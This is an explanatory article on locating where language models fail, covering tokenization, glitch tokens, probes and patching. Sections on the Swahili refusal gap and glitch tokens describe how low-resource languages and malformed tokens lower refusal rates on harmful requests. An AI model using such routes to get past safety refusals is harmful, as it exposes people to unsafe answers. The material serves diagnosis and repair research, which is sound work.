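# Locating where in a model's processing a safety-relevant failure occurs

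## From text to answer, and three places it can go wrong

Failure localisation is the attempt to find the step at which an error arises as a language model processes a prompt and produces a reply. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and a chatbot builds its replies by repeating that prediction. A false or unsafe reply reveals very little about what went wrong. The model may not have represented the prompt internally in a form that later steps could use. It may have done so, but the later steps failed to produce the right answer from it. Or the model may have had the right answer internally but not given it in the reply. A developer who retrains a model to fix the wrong one of these faults can easily waste the effort. Most of the methods for telling the faults apart come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the numbers inside a neural network and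 what they do.

### One request, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole path through a transformer in equations.

When someone types a request, a tokenizer, which is software separate from the network, first splits the text into tokens. These are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Table" can be one token or two ("ta" and "ble"). Each token corresponds to one row of a large matrix. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 2 7B). At this stage, a token's embedding doesn't depend on the tokens around it.

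Making that connection is the work of the layers. Each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers affect one another only through what they add to it. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions. Each head takes a weighted sum of the (transformed) vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the current one. Then the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, works on each position alone: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds what comes out. With x for the vector at one position, a layer does this:

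x ← x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x ← x + MLP(x)

Layers change the stream by adding vectors to it, which researchers call "writing." A later layer can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

After the last layer, the vector at the final position meets the unembedding, a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives each token a score, its logit. Because matrix multiplication distributes over addition, the logit is itself a sum:

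logit of a token = share from the embedding + shares from all attention heads + shares from all MLPs

(Models also rescale the vector just before this step, so the shares add up only if we treat the scale as fixed.) A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If there were only two tokens, with logits of 3 and 2, their probabilities would be 73% and 27%. The output margin is the difference between the two logits, which is 1 here.

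The last step is decoding, the rule for choosing a token. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit, and sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process, so if a reply happens to open with "Sure", every later token depends on that opening.

### Encoding, computation and readout failures

In an encoding failure, the information needed for a right answer never enters the model's internal states in usable form. In a computation failure, the model encodes that information but does not combine it into a result, or combines it incorrectly. For example, a model might represent that a patient takes warfarin and that the question is about aspirin, but never form the warning that the two are dangerous together. In a readout failure, the model computes the right result internally but does not express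 it in the output.

A translation task shows failures at the first and last of these places fairly clearly. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two models of 8 billion parameters on translating single words across 108 language pairs, and checked which word each of the later layers favoured (using the logit lens, which applies the final output step to an earlier layer). When one of the models, Aya-23, translated from Telugu, accuracy stayed low through the layers even with French as the target, and Bafna and colleagues conclude that the model did not comprehend the Telugu. With Marathi as the target, the middle layers often favoured the right word in English or some other well-resourced language, but the last layers then failed to put it into Marathi. Bafna and colleagues suggest reworking the last layers when the trouble is there, but they think a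 separate translation system looks like the better option when the model does not solve the task internally at all.

The boundaries between the three types are conventions, and they blur. Encoding, for instance, can continue past the embedding, because the layers have to reassemble a word that arrives in pieces. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split ordinary words artificially and traced the reassembly in Llama 2 7B mainly to layer 1, counting from 0. A few attention heads there, acting together, carry a signal from the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the last one. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" leads to nearly the same predictions as the whole word, but reassembly fails when the split is "advance" and "d", and the model predicts continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" had begun a new word. In other models the reassembly takes up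 to ten layers. Failed reassembly is an encoding failure by the definition above, since the word never arrives in usable form, although the network has already done a fair amount of computing by then.

The boundary between computation and readout is also hard to draw. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that set KEY1 to "apple", added filler, set KEY2 to "banana", and then asked for KEY1. On trials where the small model Qwen2.5-3B picked a wrong value, a probe (a simple classifier trained to predict a property from internal states) recovered the right value from the last layer 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. Karim and colleagues call this a readout-stage failure because the right value is present in the model's internal state. But selecting the value that belongs to KEY1 is the task itself, so the same error could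 also be classed as a computation failure.

Other papers divide the path differently. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes four stages: joining tokens into words, building features, building predictions, and sharpening the result. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, uses seven stores, including the raw text, the token history, the internal work and the scores, and says that one could merge or split them. Boman judges a boundary by whether an experimenter can intervene there. At decoding, an experimenter can easily do so by holding the logits fixed and changing only the rule for choosing a token. Any change in the error rate then comes from the choice and not from the scoring.

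### A request refused in English and answered in Swahili

A model may refuse a harmful request in English but answer the same request in Swahili. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found that, across three models, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in well-resourced languages to 43.9% in six poorly resourced ones, including Swahili. They point out that a model's responses alone don't show whether it failed to detect the harm or detected it but didn't act on it.

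If the fault lies in encoding, the Swahili text never produces the internal states needed to judge harm. A probe should then fail to find even the request's topic or the user's purpose. The obvious repairs are to train on more Swahili or to translate the prompt into English before giving it to the model. A fluent, on-topic, harmful answer is evidence against a complete encoding failure, since a model that had encoded nothing about the request could hardly produce one.

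If the failure is in computation, probes should find the topic and the purpose in the Swahili states, but should not find at any depth the judgement that the two together make a harmful request. Translation might still help by letting the model process the request in a way that works, but training on Swahili examples that require the missing step is a more direct repair.

If it is a readout failure, a probe can decode harmfulness in Swahili, but the model still answers. Teaching the model more Swahili would not fix this. The fix has to change the link between the harmfulness signal and the refusal, for example by strengthening the signal during generation or lowering the level at which it triggers a refusal.

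These predictions treat "this request is harmful" as the result that the model has to compute. If the result is instead defined as the decision to refuse, a harm signal that never produces that decision is a computation failure. Either definition is acceptable, so two papers can label the same failure differently even when they agree on every measurement.

Aziz and colleagues favor failure to act as the explanation. Using data from ten well-resourced languages, they found a harmfulness direction, the direction in the residual stream that separates harmful from harmless requests. It still separated the two kinds of request in most of the other languages, with an AUC above 0.85.

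AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Subtracting 1 from all five scores doesn't change the ranking, so the AUC stays the same. But a model that refuses whenever the score exceeds 0.55 would refuse two of the harmful requests before the shift and none after it.

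Aziz and colleagues report a similar shift, in which harmful prompts in low-resource languages score lower on the direction but remain separable from harmless ones. Their repair sets a new threshold using a few examples from the target language, then strengthens or removes the direction depending on the prompt. The evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title, though. A decodable signal shows that some harm information is present, but its encoding may still be weakened, which could explain the lower scores.

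### Three meanings of "where"

Asking where a model went wrong can mean asking where information is lost, where a component writes a wrong signal, or where a change would repair the output. These questions are easy to confuse, but their answers can be three different places.

Suppose a model refuses a request only if its layers' contributions total more than 0. On a harmful request in Swahili, an early layer contributes +2 in favour of refusing and a later layer contributes −3, so the total is −1 and the model answers. Three different changes would each make it refuse: raising the early layer's contribution to +4, which brings the total to +1; removing the later layer's contribution, which brings it to +2; or lowering the threshold to −2, which the original total already exceeds. Because all three work, the success of any one doesn't show which part was at fault.

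Locating the failure requires a case that goes right for comparison. Two imaginary models both contain the faulty Swahili sum and handle English properly.

| | Harmful, English | Harmless, English | Harmful, Swahili | Harmless, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: early signal too weak in Swahili | 4 − 3 = +1 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Model B: late layer too strong in Swahili | 2 − 1 = +1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 − 3 = −3 |

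Both models refuse the harmful English request and answer the other three, so they behave identically. The fault is in the early layer in Model A and in the later layer in Model B. Both models still contain the information needed to tell harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones, since the harmful ones total −1 and the harmless ones −3, and a probe on the total would separate them without error. The cause still matters for the repair, because lowering the threshold to −2 for every prompt fixes Model A but makes Model B refuse harmless English requests, whose total of −1 is now above the threshold.

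In real networks, the layer where information is easiest to find may not be one where it affects the output. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B represents a conversation partner's expertise when the partner never states it. A probe was most accurate at layer 8, at 79% where chance is 25%, and was near chance by layer 40. Adding the difference between the model's activations for an expert and a novice partner moved a reading at the last layer by 1% of the possible amount when added at layer 8, and by 86% when added at layer 36. The method surely produces some of that rise, since a vector added late passes through fewer layers that could disturb it before the reading. But the late additions also changed about a third of the five most likely next tokens, while the additions at layer 8 changed almost none. The study used one model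 and 28 synthetic dialogues, so the exact layer numbers should not carry much weight.

Finding the component that writes a signal is a separate task, because a component can look decisive when signals from many earlier components meet there. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore copy weights instead of internal states. They copy the weights of one attention head or neuron from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model, then measure how much of an internal instruction-following signal comes back. Their candidate sources are in shallow layers, while heads in the middle layers gather the signal and pass it on. "Source" here means whatever differs between the two models, which may not account for the whole capability.

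*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is the classic warning that the layer where a fact seems to be stored may not be the best place to change it. For 652 facts known to GPT-J, an early open model, the researchers scrambled the subject of the prompt and measured how strongly each layer's states helped restore the right answer. They then edited the weights at various layers to overwrite the fact. At layer 6, the correlation between this measurement and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the measurement raised that to only 94.8%. Overwriting a true fact with a false one is not the same as repairing a failure, but many repairs rest on the assumption this result contradicts, that edits work best where the measurement locates their target.

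Boman defines a system as *sensitive* at a stage if an intervention there changes its error rate. A drop in errors shows only sensitivity, because the stages interact. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied factual questions that models got wrong. They edited the final vector to give the right answer as much support as it has in typical successes. In most models, this put the right first token on top in most of the failures, though most of the full answers stayed wrong. They add that such an edit does not identify the upstream cause. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress that when a component is removed, later components can partly compensate, so the measured effect reflects both the removed component and the reaction of everything after it.

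### Why output scores do not settle it

Models A and B give the same four outputs, so outputs alone cannot distinguish them. Logits and probabilities carry more detail than a refusal or an answer, and a pair of scores based on them might distinguish the models without anyone examining their internals. In July 2026, Saldaña Ulloa reported three attempts at something close to this in *Reading Without a Reader*, but judged none of them valid.

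The idea came from neurology, where some brain injuries abolish reading but spare writing, and others do the reverse. Saldaña Ulloa counted a language model as reading when it gave a correct form a higher probability than one wrong competitor, and as writing when greedy decoding produced the correct form. The plan was to sort test items into a four-cell table and look for items on which only one ability failed.

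One of those cells, "writes it but cannot read it", must be empty when both forms are single tokens, whatever happens inside the model. If greedy decoding produces a token, that token has the highest score in the entire vocabulary, so it also scores higher than the one competitor. Forms longer than one token can fill the cell, but a fair comparison needs both forms to have the same number of tokens. Of 50 items built for the purpose, only one met both conditions in the two tokenizers.

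So Saldaña Ulloa instead ablated (disabled) one component at a time to test whether this damaged reading or writing more. That comparison requires a common scale for the two kinds of damage, and there wasn't one. In GPT-2, the largest damage to writing was more than a hundred times the median, so each of three attempted scales mainly measured how badly the ablation had broken the model. Comparing ranks removed that problem, but rank differences have a ceiling of 1 and chance alone produced values up to 0.96, so no component could stand out.

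The remaining attempt tested whether damage to reading and damage to writing were correlated across components. They were, with rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.48. But both scores start from the log-probability of the right form. The reading score subtracts the competitor's log-probability from it, and the writing score subtracts the top token's, so anything that shifts the right form's log-probability moves both scores. That shared term accounted for 96% of the variance in writing damage and 57% in reading damage, and removing it algebraically reduced the correlation to a marginal 0.13.

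The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the figures for damage may not carry over to larger ones. The argument about the empty cell is purely logical and holds at any size. Saldaña Ulloa concludes that no pair of output-side scores can isolate one ability, since all such scores come from a single next-token distribution. That seems a little strong for three failed designs, and Saldaña Ulloa leaves open whether longer generations, scored against a reference text, could do better. The claim about reading and writing is only that these operations on the output could not separate them, not that they are indistinguishable inside the model.

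## Experiments that change only how the input is encoded

A model's scores on one prompt don't distinguish the three kinds of failure, but researchers can learn more by changing the prompt's tokens while keeping its meaning and the model's weights the same. If a wrong answer then becomes right, the model already had the knowledge and later processing that the answer needs, and something about the original form kept them from working. If the answer stays wrong, the form probably wasn't the problem, or at least not all of it.

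In the strictest version, the text stays identical character for character, and only the cuts between tokens move. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, define the ideal formally. Let x be a piece of text and T(x) the set of all token sequences that spell it. The tokenizer always picks the same one, the canonical tokenization. A model f has tokenization invariance if, for any two sequences t₁ and t₂ in T(x),

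f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂)

In a looser version of the experiment, the researcher rewords the prompt, say from "$5" to "5 dollars", and has to judge whether the meaning stayed the same.

### Byte-pair encoding and its leftovers

Most current models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with single bytes (for English, single letters), merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough.

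Suppose the sample contains "cat" ten times, "car" four times and "bat" three times. The most common pair is "c" and "a", with 14 occurrences, so "ca" becomes a token. The next merge joins "ca" and "t" into "cat", and the one after joins "ca" and "r" into "car". Every "ca" in the sample is now inside a longer token, so a network trained on this text would never receive "ca" by itself, but BPE still keeps it in the vocabulary. If a user types "cab", the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order and produces "ca" and "b", and the network has to use an embedding for "ca" that it never learned.

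Fragments like this are one source of under-trained tokens. Another is a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the network's. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, criticise developers for reusing old tokenizers by default, often on material those tokenizers don't suit.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) were clustering the embeddings of GPT models when they noticed that the same odd strings kept appearing near the centre of the whole set. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat one of these, " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Readers commenting on their post, *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, traced several of the strings to the usernames of people who counted upwards together on a Reddit forum, one number per comment. The names were presumably frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer but mostly absent from the text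 used to train the network.

The comments also give a reason to be cautious about calling this an encoding failure. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up embeddings and to score output tokens, and each training step lowers the output score of a token that never appears in the training data. So a model may fail to repeat such a token because it can't interpret it, or because it has learned never to produce it.

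Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, automated the search. In models with separate input and output matrices, they looked for unusually short input embeddings. In the others, they looked for output embeddings close to those of tokens known to be unused. They then tested the suspected tokens by prompting the model to repeat them. Confirmed cases typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. Two models that share a tokenizer illustrate the role of mismatched data. GPT-NeoX 20B, trained on the same text as the tokenizer, had 10 confirmed cases, while OLMo 7B, trained on other text, had 178.

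### Repairing glitch tokens in a frozen model

A "glitch token" is any token that makes a model behave strangely. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (October 2026) tried to repair such tokens without changing the model. They count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By that broad standard, 12% to 20% of each vocabulary counts as glitch tokens, far more than Land and Bartolo found. About a fifth of these tokens fail only the counting test, but dropping that test did not change the ranking of the repair methods.

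Tang and colleagues tried to repair glitch tokens in two models by deleting the merges that create them, so that the tokenizer falls back on smaller pieces. This fixed 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 10% and 6% of the normal ones, leaving both vocabularies with more faulty tokens than before. The tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure", for example, so deleting that merge also splits the ordinary word into smaller pieces.

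GlitchPatch therefore lets the tokenizer run as usual and swaps individual tokens afterwards. For each glitch token, the software lists other ways to spell the same bytes, using only tokens that passed all three tests. It shortlists up to eight with a cheap estimate of how reliable the pieces are, tries each on the frozen model, and discards any that fails one of three check questions. The survivors get a score from 12 more questions:

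score = (failures fixed ÷ 12) − 2 × (successes broken ÷ earlier successes) − 0.02 × (tokens added ÷ 8)

GlitchPatch adds the best replacement for a token to a lookup table if that replacement scores above 0.05 and passes four more questions. When a prompt arrives, GlitchPatch replaces every token that has an entry in the table, and the model processes the new sequence with its weights unchanged. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome" describes a game about building forts. It correctly describes an icon library when the word has a space in the middle. With GlitchPatch, the model gives a relevant answer even without the space.

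Across ten models, the substitutions fixed 85.1% of the glitch tokens. Normal tokens keep their original form, so none of them can get worse when tested alone. The choice of split matters a good deal. Always undoing the last merge, but only for the glitch token itself, fixed 38% to 44% of glitch tokens in the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it. About 5% of the glitch tokens in one model had no alternative spelling, so GlitchPatch cannot fix them.

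Repeating and spelling single tokens is an artificial test, so Tang and colleagues also tested 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models in three more realistic tasks: answering a question about a named thing, copying a sentence, and completing code that uses the token as a name. The unrepaired models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens. GlitchPatch raised mean accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%, with the largest gains in answering questions (43.7% to 69.3%) and copying (39.5% to 65.7%).

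They also ran a safety test on three models, using 1,000 harmful requests per model, each containing a glitch token. The share of unsafe responses fell from 23.4% to 6.1%. They compared this with three earlier repairs that work inside the model. GlitchProber corrects internal activations during processing, GlitchEdit rewrites the embeddings of the faulty tokens, and GlitchCleaner adds a small trained module that switches on when such a token appears.

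| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Accuracy on the three tasks | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | – | 45.2% | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber | activations | 24.6% | 46.8% | 21.2% |
| GlitchEdit | embeddings | 58.4% | 51.9% | 8.8% |
| GlitchCleaner | added module in the MLPs | 70.7% | 57.9% | 15.6% |
| GlitchPatch | input tokens | 85.1% | 67.8% | 6.1% |

The case for an encoding failure is that GlitchPatch works without changing any layer's weights. If the model had no knowledge of the icon library, or no working link between a harmful request and a refusal, encoding the same bytes differently could not supply it. The later layers evidently work once they get usable input. The same group's earlier paper, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), also suggests an encoding failure. In its own tests, editing the embedding layer alone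 cut the average rate of unsafe responses from 96.36% to 2.87%.

The ranking of the four repairs is weaker evidence of where the failure occurs, since a poor result may only reflect a poor method. Repairs closer to the input also don't always do better; for example, GlitchCleaner acts later than GlitchEdit but fixes more tokens.

The copying results are also ambiguous. With the glitch token gone from the prompt, the model can copy the replacement pieces one by one and never has to produce the glitch token itself, so the substitution avoids an output-side fault like GPT-2's as well as an input-side one. The questions about named things avoid most of this problem, since a good answer needn't contain the token. A test on running text avoids it more thoroughly. Tang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the 32 tokens after a glitch token, which are identical with and without the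 repair. The repair reduced the prediction loss by 3.8% on average. This improvement is small, but it can't be explained by changes in how the model writes the glitch token.

Tang and colleagues do not report how well the models handle the same tasks with ordinary names, so some of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with tokens. They also do not report how often the models respond unsafely to the same harmful requests without a glitch token, so it is unclear whether 6.1% is the normal rate.

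Glitch tokens explain only a small part of what goes wrong in everyday use. On four standard benchmarks, 1.9% of the items contained one. GlitchPatch altered the input of 489 items and changed the outcome of seven, improving five and worsening two.

### Odd splits usually keep their meaning

GlitchPatch works only because models can handle token sequences that rarely or never appeared in training. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the extent of this ability by running three models on 20 benchmarks, with ordinary English prompts split at random or into single characters.

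| Model | Performance kept, random splits | Performance kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

An unusual split differs from a glitch token because the pieces are familiar and only their combination is new. The layers can often put the word back together, although they fail to do so for "advance" and "d" in Llama 2 7B. It is therefore risky to blame the tokenizer just because the tokens look awkward. *Debugging code world models* (2026), for example, studies models that predict what a program will do. The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but that token does not appear when "a-.-.b" is tokenized, and the paper concludes that the model cannot find the separator and so splits the string wrongly. That may be right, but a model that can recognise words from single letters might also recognise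 a separator from its parts. Re-splitting the string to see whether the error goes away would be a fairly simple check.

In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) make a similar inference from more than 11,000 trials in which models had to replace part of a text. They argue that because the task is so simple, failures must come from the tokenizer rather than from gaps in knowledge. This argument does not account for faults in the processing steps between the tokenizer and the model's knowledge.

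Zheng and colleagues also found cases where the standard split hurts performance. Llama-3.1 splits long numbers into groups of three from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000", "0". Grouping from the right gives "1", "000", "000", with the breaks where a person would put the commas. This change raised accuracy on sums and differences of ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2% with no training. The model was evidently better at arithmetic than its results with the standard split showed, and the evidence that the encoding caused the errors seems about as strong here as it is for glitch tokens.

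A failure that appears when the encoding changes can still arise later in processing. Base models, which have had no training in following instructions, respond badly when the prompt arrives as single characters. One began its reply to a request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear". Yet when Zheng and colleagues asked the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to repeat oddly split words, it got 90.8% right, nearly the same as the instruction-trained version (92.0%). Neither version could reliably tell an oddly split word from a misspelled one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the base model treats the prompt as misspelled text and continues in the same style, while the trained one has learned to reply fluently whatever the prompt looks like. If so, the base model identifies the words, and the failure occurs when it generates the reply.

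The good results hold mainly for English. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the experiment in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7% of its performance, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. With single characters, the losses were 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively. Performance fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. For nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, Qwen's normal tokenization is so close to single characters that little was left to vary, and Ghosh and Jyothi left these languages out of the main comparison. The method is therefore hardest to apply in some of the languages where an encoding failure is most plausible.

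### Rewording maths problems

Rewording an input changes more than where the text is split into tokens, so the effects are harder to interpret. In *Fragile Reasoning* (April 2026), Han, Rizk and Santosh took 677 school maths problems and either swapped the characters' names or changed how numbers were written, for example from "60%" to "60 percent". They counted a flip whenever a model solved the original but not the new version.

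| Model | All flips | New names | Rewritten numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates are high for changes that no reader would notice, but they count only problems the model got right before rewording and wrong after. A model near the limit of its ability will also get some problems right only after rewording. Without a count of those, it is unclear how much of the flip rate reflects harm from the new wording and how much is ordinary instability.

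Han and colleagues then used the logit lens to find the first layer at which a model favoured different tokens for the two versions of a problem. On average, this happened roughly two layers earlier in flipped pairs than in stable ones. In Mistral, for example, the averages were layer 9.1 for flipped pairs and 11.6 for stable ones. We can infer little about encoding from this, because the internal states could have differed well before the favoured tokens did.

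Han and colleagues' activation patching is more informative. For 60 flipped problems per model, they copied the internal states at the changed positions from the original run into the reworded run, one layer at a time, and checked whether the right answer came back. It did in 43 cases for Llama-3, three for Mistral and none for Qwen. If the rewording had damaged only the encoding of the changed words, restoring the original states at those words should have recovered the right answers in all three models. That explanation fits Llama-3 fairly well. For the other two, they conclude that the disturbance spreads across many layers and components. The method may also suit some rewordings badly, since the two runs don't line up if "5 dollars" and "$5" have different numbers of tokens.

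Their ablation results add to the doubt. Zeroing the output of one attention or MLP block restored the correct answer at some layer in many of the failures that patching could not fix, including 29 of the 60 in Qwen when the block was an MLP. With 28 layers to try, a nearly tied answer may well become correct by chance. Repairs aimed at the suspected layers, by steering (adding a correction vector to the internal states) or retraining, recovered few of the flipped problems, at best 12.2% in Llama-3, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. Han and colleagues had predicted from the patching that repairs would work best in Llama-3, where the fault looked easiest to locate.

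Similar flips may have different causes. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined GSM-Symbolic, a test that varies the details of maths problems. For the small model gemma-2b, the drop in accuracy vanished with a more structured prompt. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only remaining explanation was that the models had learned patterns from their training data. In other models, larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, accounted for some of the drop.

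An error that persists when the format changes can be easier to interpret. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) had gemini-3.7-flash give its counts in different formats. Errors of exactly 100 persisted, which rules out the writing of the final answer as their source.

### When a new format hides a later fault

Changing the input's form may also correct the answer by stopping a faulty later component from interfering, without changing how the model encodes the important words.

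For example, many models have wrongly said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes this error to the tokenizer, which splits the decimals into "9", ".", "11" and "9", ".", "9", so that the model compares 11 with 9. But Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that Llama-3.1-8B's answer to a nearly identical question, about 9.8 and 9.11, depended on the text around it. The model was always wrong in a question-and-answer layout and always right in a plainer layout that ended in "Answer:".

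Someone who had tried only these two layouts might well conclude that the first one spoils the encoding of the numbers. Sandoval instead copied the output of the attention heads at layer 10 from the plain layout into the failing one, and the answer came out right. Copying in the other direction made the plain layout fail. The same swap at layer 9 or layer 11 did nothing. So the model had the digits in usable form even in the failing layout, and the layout changed what a middle layer did with them. (The fault may still begin earlier, since the heads at layer 10 work on whatever the layers below have written.)

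Sandoval's other number pairs also suggest that the tokenizer is not the full explanation. If the model simply compared the digits after the point, it should also get 8.7 and 8.12 wrong, but it answered correctly in both layouts. This evidence is limited, however, because only two of the five pairs showed the error in the question-and-answer layout, and the repair worked on one of them. The 1,000 runs per layout add little evidence because they repeat one question with randomness switched off.

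A more direct test of the tokenizer account would keep the failing layout and re-split only the two decimals. GlitchPatch is closer to that design than the rewording studies are because it changes only a few tokens, but the substitution makes the prompt slightly longer and shifts everything after it. Tang and colleagues checked for side effects by asking about the ordinary words next to a repaired token, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. This makes a general effect on later processing unlikely, but a later component could still fail on the glitch token in particular. Researchers have to examine the model's internal states to tell whether the cause is such a component or a missing meaning.

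## Probes: what a model's internal states contain

Researchers usually tell the three kinds of failure apart with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states. Probe results are easy to over-interpret, because some of what a probe appears to detect in the model may come from the probe's own training.

### Training a probe

A researcher collects prompts with known labels, say questions that do or don't need information from outside the model, and runs the frozen model on each. From every run, the researcher keeps the vector h at one layer and one token position. A linear probe has a list of weights w, one for each number in h, and an offset b. It predicts

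p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w · h multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into a probability. With h = (2, 1), w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the total is 1 and p is 0.73. To find the weights, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−y(w · h + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the training prompts and y is 1 for one label and −1 for the other. The first term is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second penalises large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting quirks of particular prompts.

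A linear probe can easily fit quirks of its training set. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers in each state, and Choo and colleagues trained on 1,600 prompts. With more numbers than prompts, a linear probe can nearly always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. So only accuracy on held-out prompts counts, and those prompts should differ from the training ones in more than a few words. Choo and colleagues wrote their queries in families of eight that shared a scenario, and put each whole family in either the training set or the test set. They also tested on five subject areas absent from the training scenarios, and on questions from other benchmarks. They chose the layer on a separate set of 160 queries, because picking the best of 32 layers on the test set would overstate the probe's accuracy.

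The token position matters as much as the layer. A state depends only on the text up to its own position, so a probe at the last token of the prompt can reflect the whole question but none of the reply. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. For trivia questions put to Mistral-7B-Instruct, the AUC was 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the end of the answer itself (for example, "Hartford" in a reply that goes on to describe the city). It was only 0.71 at the last token of the reply, so probing there alone would have underestimated what the states contain.

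High probe accuracy on held-out prompts shows that the information is present in a form a linear probe can extract, but not that the model's later layers extract it. In Okamoto and Sarti's study of a partner's expertise, changing the signal at the layer where the probe was most accurate had almost no effect on the output. Low accuracy is even weaker evidence, since the information may be at another position or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

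### Checking that the probe isn't doing the work

A probe that predicts a word's part of speech with 97% accuracy may be using grammatical information in the model's states, or it may have memorised each word's usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much a probe can achieve by memorisation alone. They gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "dog" might get label 17 wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers.

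| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three look equally good on the real task, but the large MLP could have got most of its score by memorising, which is the main reason researchers prefer linear probes. The same check can also change which layer seems to hold the information. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Some of the first layer's advantage in accuracy probably came from word identities being easier to read there.

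A control task needs to be adapted to the shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a state copied from a model's written reasoning would restore a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control's by 0.26 on average in Qwen 2.5 7B and by 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B.

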